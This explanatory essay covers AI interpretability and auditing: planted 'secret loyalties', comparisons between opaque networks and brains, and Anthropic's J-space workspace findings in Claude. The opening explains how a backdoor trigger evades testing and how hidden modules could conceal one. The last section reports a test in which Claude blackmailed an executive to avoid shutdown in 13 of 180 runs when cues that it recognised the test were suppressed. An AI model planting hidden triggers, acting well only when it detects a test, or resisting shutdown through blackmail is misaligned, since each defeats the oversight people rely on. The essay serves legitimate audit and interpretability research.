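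Ordinary testing could easily miss a loyalty planted in a model. Suppose the model changes its behaviour only when it reads a certain sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ such sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. The people who planted the loyalty can also make sure it doesn't show up in the tests they know about.

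Auditors have a few ways round this problem. Someone must have trained the loyalty into the model, so auditors could search the training data for suspicious examples, if the company kept complete, unaltered records. They could also examine the model's internals. In the exercise that Amodei described, several teams found a planted flaw, but they knew there was one to find, and nobody was trying to defeat their tools.

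If FlexOlmo behaved suspiciously, its operators could remove the seven owners' separate modules one at a time and see when the behaviour stopped. But the design also lets people add modules trained on data that nobody else may see. This privacy makes a hospital willing to contribute, but an owner could also use it to plant a secret behaviour, and auditors would have no training examples to search.

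Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with models, and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems. An audit does little good if it is run by the people it is meant to check, so auditors would need to be independent of them. They would also need access to the weights, freedom to report what they find, and a way to check that the model they inspected is the one the company or army deploys.

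## The comparison with human and animal brains

Ana's bank lets its loan officers decide on loans even though it can't read their brains. People draw different conclusions from comparing opaque models with brains. Some think it is unfair to ask machines for more openness than people can offer. Others conclude that anything intelligent will be unreadable, or that researchers who study neural networks will make as little progress as those who study brains.

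### Asking more of machines than of people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people worry about opaque algorithms because they have too flattering a view of human decision-makers. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, demanding that it be more transparent is a mistake. Zerilli and colleagues still think a machine should give the kind of reasons a person would give, such as "her debts are too high for her income", but they don't think regulators should require an account of its inner workings. Hinton's question about the AI surgeon relies on a similar comparison.

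There is good evidence that people often don't know the reasons for their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

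In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph, then asked why he or she had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in about 13% of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. In the other trials, participants usually explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

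These answers, much like post-hoc explanations of a black box, are plausible but not faithful. Language models give such answers too. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that when researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers, its description had little to do with its actual calculation.

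Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them. The first premise is therefore fairly strong, at least for the reasons people give, but the second is weaker. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. Several differences between people and machines could justify this.

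People are built alike and grow up in similar ways, so we can often guess how someone will handle an unusual case. A network that has read thousands of X-rays correctly might still diagnose pneumonia from the word "portable" printed on the image, but a radiologist with the same record won't. A good record on ordinary cases is therefore better evidence about a person than about a network.

We can also question people and hold them liable. A judge's stated reason may not be his real one, but lawyers can check it against the case file, a higher court can reject it, and the next defendant can ask him to apply it again. A court can't fine or imprison a network, but it can fine a bank that uses one, so this difference is mainly a reason for clear rules about who is liable for a network's mistakes.

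Copying a network also copies its prejudices. Suppose one loan officer in 20 distrusts freelancers. A bank with 100 officers employs about five such officers, and a freelancer who is refused can apply again and will probably get someone else. If a network has a one-in-20 chance of learning the same prejudice, the expected number of unfair refusals is the same. But usually there will be none, and occasionally the network will treat every freelancer unfairly at every bank that uses it. On the other hand, the bank can test one network on 10,000 invented applications overnight and, if it finds the prejudice, try to correct it for everyone at once, which it can't do with 100 officers.

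The bank can't hire a loan officer with a readable brain, but it may be able to replace its network with an additive model that is nearly as accurate. At most, then, the comparison with people shows that opacity alone is a poor reason to ban a machine that outperforms the people it replaces. It doesn't justify using a network where a readable model would do as well.

### Whether intelligence has to be opaque

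Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020) that brains and large networks are opaque for the same reason. Evolution and learning fit a brain to the world by keeping whatever works, and a brain gains nothing from being easy to understand.

A flexible model can learn from thousands of points spread densely along a curve that follows a simple formula. It can then predict new points between the old ones very well without finding the formula, though it may fail badly outside the range it has seen. Hasson and colleagues call this *direct fit*. They think brains and neural networks can often rely on it because their experience is so broad that most new cases fall between old ones. If so, there may be no short rule inside them for a researcher to discover.

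Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can write the code for training a network to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines, but the trained network stores what it has learned about how objects look in millions of weights. They suspect that brains are similar, and that the rules by which a brain develops and learns will be easier to understand than the finished brain.

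A trained model could be readable even though ordinary training doesn't aim for readability. Tree rings show a tree's age, although they didn't evolve for that purpose. Length doesn't rule out readability either. A dictionary is too long to memorise, but anyone can look up a word in it.

Researchers have sometimes found that a trained network follows a short rule that nobody programmed. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, a 2019 review, describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge which objects in a scene were nearer, using one image for each eye. The network had to work out which points in the two images showed the same spot. By tracing the weights, the researchers found that it did this mainly by suppressing wrong matches, and less by looking for right ones.

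Brains are partly readable too. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. One neuron responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly anyone else. But each patient saw only about a hundred pictures, so the neuron may also have responded to other things, as the cat-and-car neuron did.

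Such neurons are an extreme case of *sparse* activity, in which only a small fraction of neurons are active at once. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, found that sparsity can arise as a side effect of training networks to remove random noise from small photographs. With enough noise, most neurons stayed off most of the time, and many of the rest came to detect edges or spots of light, as neurons in animals' visual systems do. The networks stayed sparse after he gradually removed the noise, with no noticeable loss of performance. But sparse activity doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a clear meaning. Dehaene and Naccache mention recordings from monkeys that hint at overlapping codes in the front of the brain, which would be more like superposition.

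### Remembering examples

Some psychologists think people classify things partly by comparing them with remembered examples, roughly as a nearest-neighbour model does. Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model from 1986 puts this in two formulas:

> similarity = e^(−c × distance)
>
> chance of choosing a category = total similarity to its examples ÷ total similarity to all examples

Here c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose c is 1 and a loan officer remembers the four borrowers closest to Ana, at distances of 1 (Boris), 2 (Carla), 4 (Dev) and 5 (Elif). Their similarities to Ana are 0.368, 0.135, 0.018 and 0.007. Boris and Dev defaulted, and their similarities add up to 0.386 out of a total of 0.528, so the chance that the officer classes Ana as a likely defaulter is 73%. In Nosofsky's model, people can also pay more attention to one property than another, which changes the distances.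 The officer may therefore have her own weighting of debts against years in a job.

Bricken found that the attention mechanism in transformer language models closely approximates an older theory of human memory, in which a stored pattern's influence also falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the cue.

Nosofsky's model predicts many of people's choices in experiments, but other theories, in which people remember an average or a rule, can explain some of the same results. Even if the officer relies on Boris, she may not know it, and she couldn't tell Ana how much he affected her decision. So a system can use individual examples, yet people may be unable to trace its decisions to them unless it also keeps a record.

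At most, direct fit shows that ordinary training won't reliably produce a readable model. It gives no reason to think that people can't read part of a trained model, or build one to be readable from the start. It is also more relevant to vision and language than to Ana's loan, because the bank's few dozen columns and noisy outcomes leave far less for a complicated model to learn.

### A chip that neuroscientists couldn't explain

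Neuroscientists often blame slow progress on a lack of data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying common neuroscience methods to a 1970s computer chip. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the pair could check their results against a known answer. They simulated all of its roughly 3,500 transistors and treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as its behaviours.

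"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers switched off each transistor in a chip running video games, as if damaging one spot in a brain at a time. Some transistors were essential for one game but not the others. A neuroscientist might have concluded that they were "Donkey Kong transistors", but they did simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that were not specific to any game. The activity of other transistors followed the brightness of the screen, but this revealed little about their function. The methods found real patterns but never came close to showing how the chip processes information.

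Researchers who study neural networks can record every neuron, change any weight and rerun the same input as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Jonas and Kording had this kind of access to the chip, but their analyses still didn't explain how it processed information. Full access lets researchers test ideas quickly, but they still have to come up with the ideas.

A chip differs from a brain in ways that may make the test too hard. Engineers designed it to work exactly, so switching off one transistor can crash it, whereas a trained network usually gets only slightly worse when it loses a neuron. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using trained networks as the test case instead, because they resemble brains more closely and researchers can still observe everything in them. In an earlier test of this kind,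 in 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained image networks while discouraging neurons from responding to just one class of object. Accuracy didn't fall, and sometimes rose slightly, so a neuron that responds to a single class isn't necessarily important to the network's performance.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that researchers can know every connection in an artificial network, its learning rule and every example it has seen, and still have to decide what would count as understanding it. The paper gives a simple example of an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections restrict the activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe what all the neurons are doing. Nobody knows how much of a large language model researchers could summarise this way.

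### A "global workspace" in Claude

*Global workspace theory*, an idea from neuroscience that Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, has recently proved useful for studying language models. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel outside awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

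In July 2026 Anthropic reported something similar in its Claude models, in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), and a much longer paper by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers wanted to find what a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. They used a tool called the *Jacobian lens*:

> J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in this layer)
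>
> word scores = output weights × J × this layer's activations

They averaged across 1,000 texts and all later positions in each text. (The full version also rescales the numbers before the last multiplication.) For every token in the vocabulary, this gives a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. The *J-space* is the part of the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

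In one test, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 such questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same swap could also change several kinds of answer, as when replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. But in a wider set of 192 such trials, only 76 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength.

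Gurnee and colleagues then divided the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

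The J-space mattered much less for routine work. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across many layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions almost to zero, but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative.

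### How far the likeness goes

These experiments are good evidence that the model reasons partly with a small set of representations that people can read as words. The comparison with brains helped by suggesting what to test. The researchers had selected the directions only for their effect on the model's output, so it wasn't obvious that the model would also use them for reasoning that it doesn't write out.

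Nanda found this part of the paper convincing and reports in his commentary that his team reproduced the main results on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The poetry and arithmetic results didn't replicate, which he thinks could be due to his team's mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those results are weak evidence that Qwen was using the intermediate step.

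There is less evidence that the J-space is a workspace in the full sense of the theory. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in another of the commentaries, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but aren't sure that these form one connected system, because they could become available by many separate routes. The theory also requires specialised modules that send information to the workspace and receive information from it, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found any.

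Another difference is that signals in a brain can circulate and keep a thought active, whereas in Claude they pass through the layers once for each token. Claude can instead look back at earlier tokens, which gives it a far better record of the recent past than human memory does. Capacity is harder to compare. People can hold perhaps three or four items in mind, while Claude's workspace has about 25 directions active at a time, but many of those directions overlap in meaning. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the layers of the workspace.

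None of this settles whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain, although they consider the paper by Gurnee and colleagues the strongest evidence for consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced so far.

For someone checking a model, the more important limit is that some processing happens outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Claude can track the length of a line of text and break it in the right place without any number appearing in the J-space. The number appears only when someone asks for it. A harmful habit that the model had practised enough could also leave no trace there.

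Even a visible thought can be hard to interpret. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed these words. Claude seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised the test, as in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Nanda warns that suppressing the words also makes the model less likely to write them, which could itself change its decision. Neuroscientists can't yet do a similar experiment with a person's thoughts, so researchers who study networks have a better chance of finding out which explanation is right.
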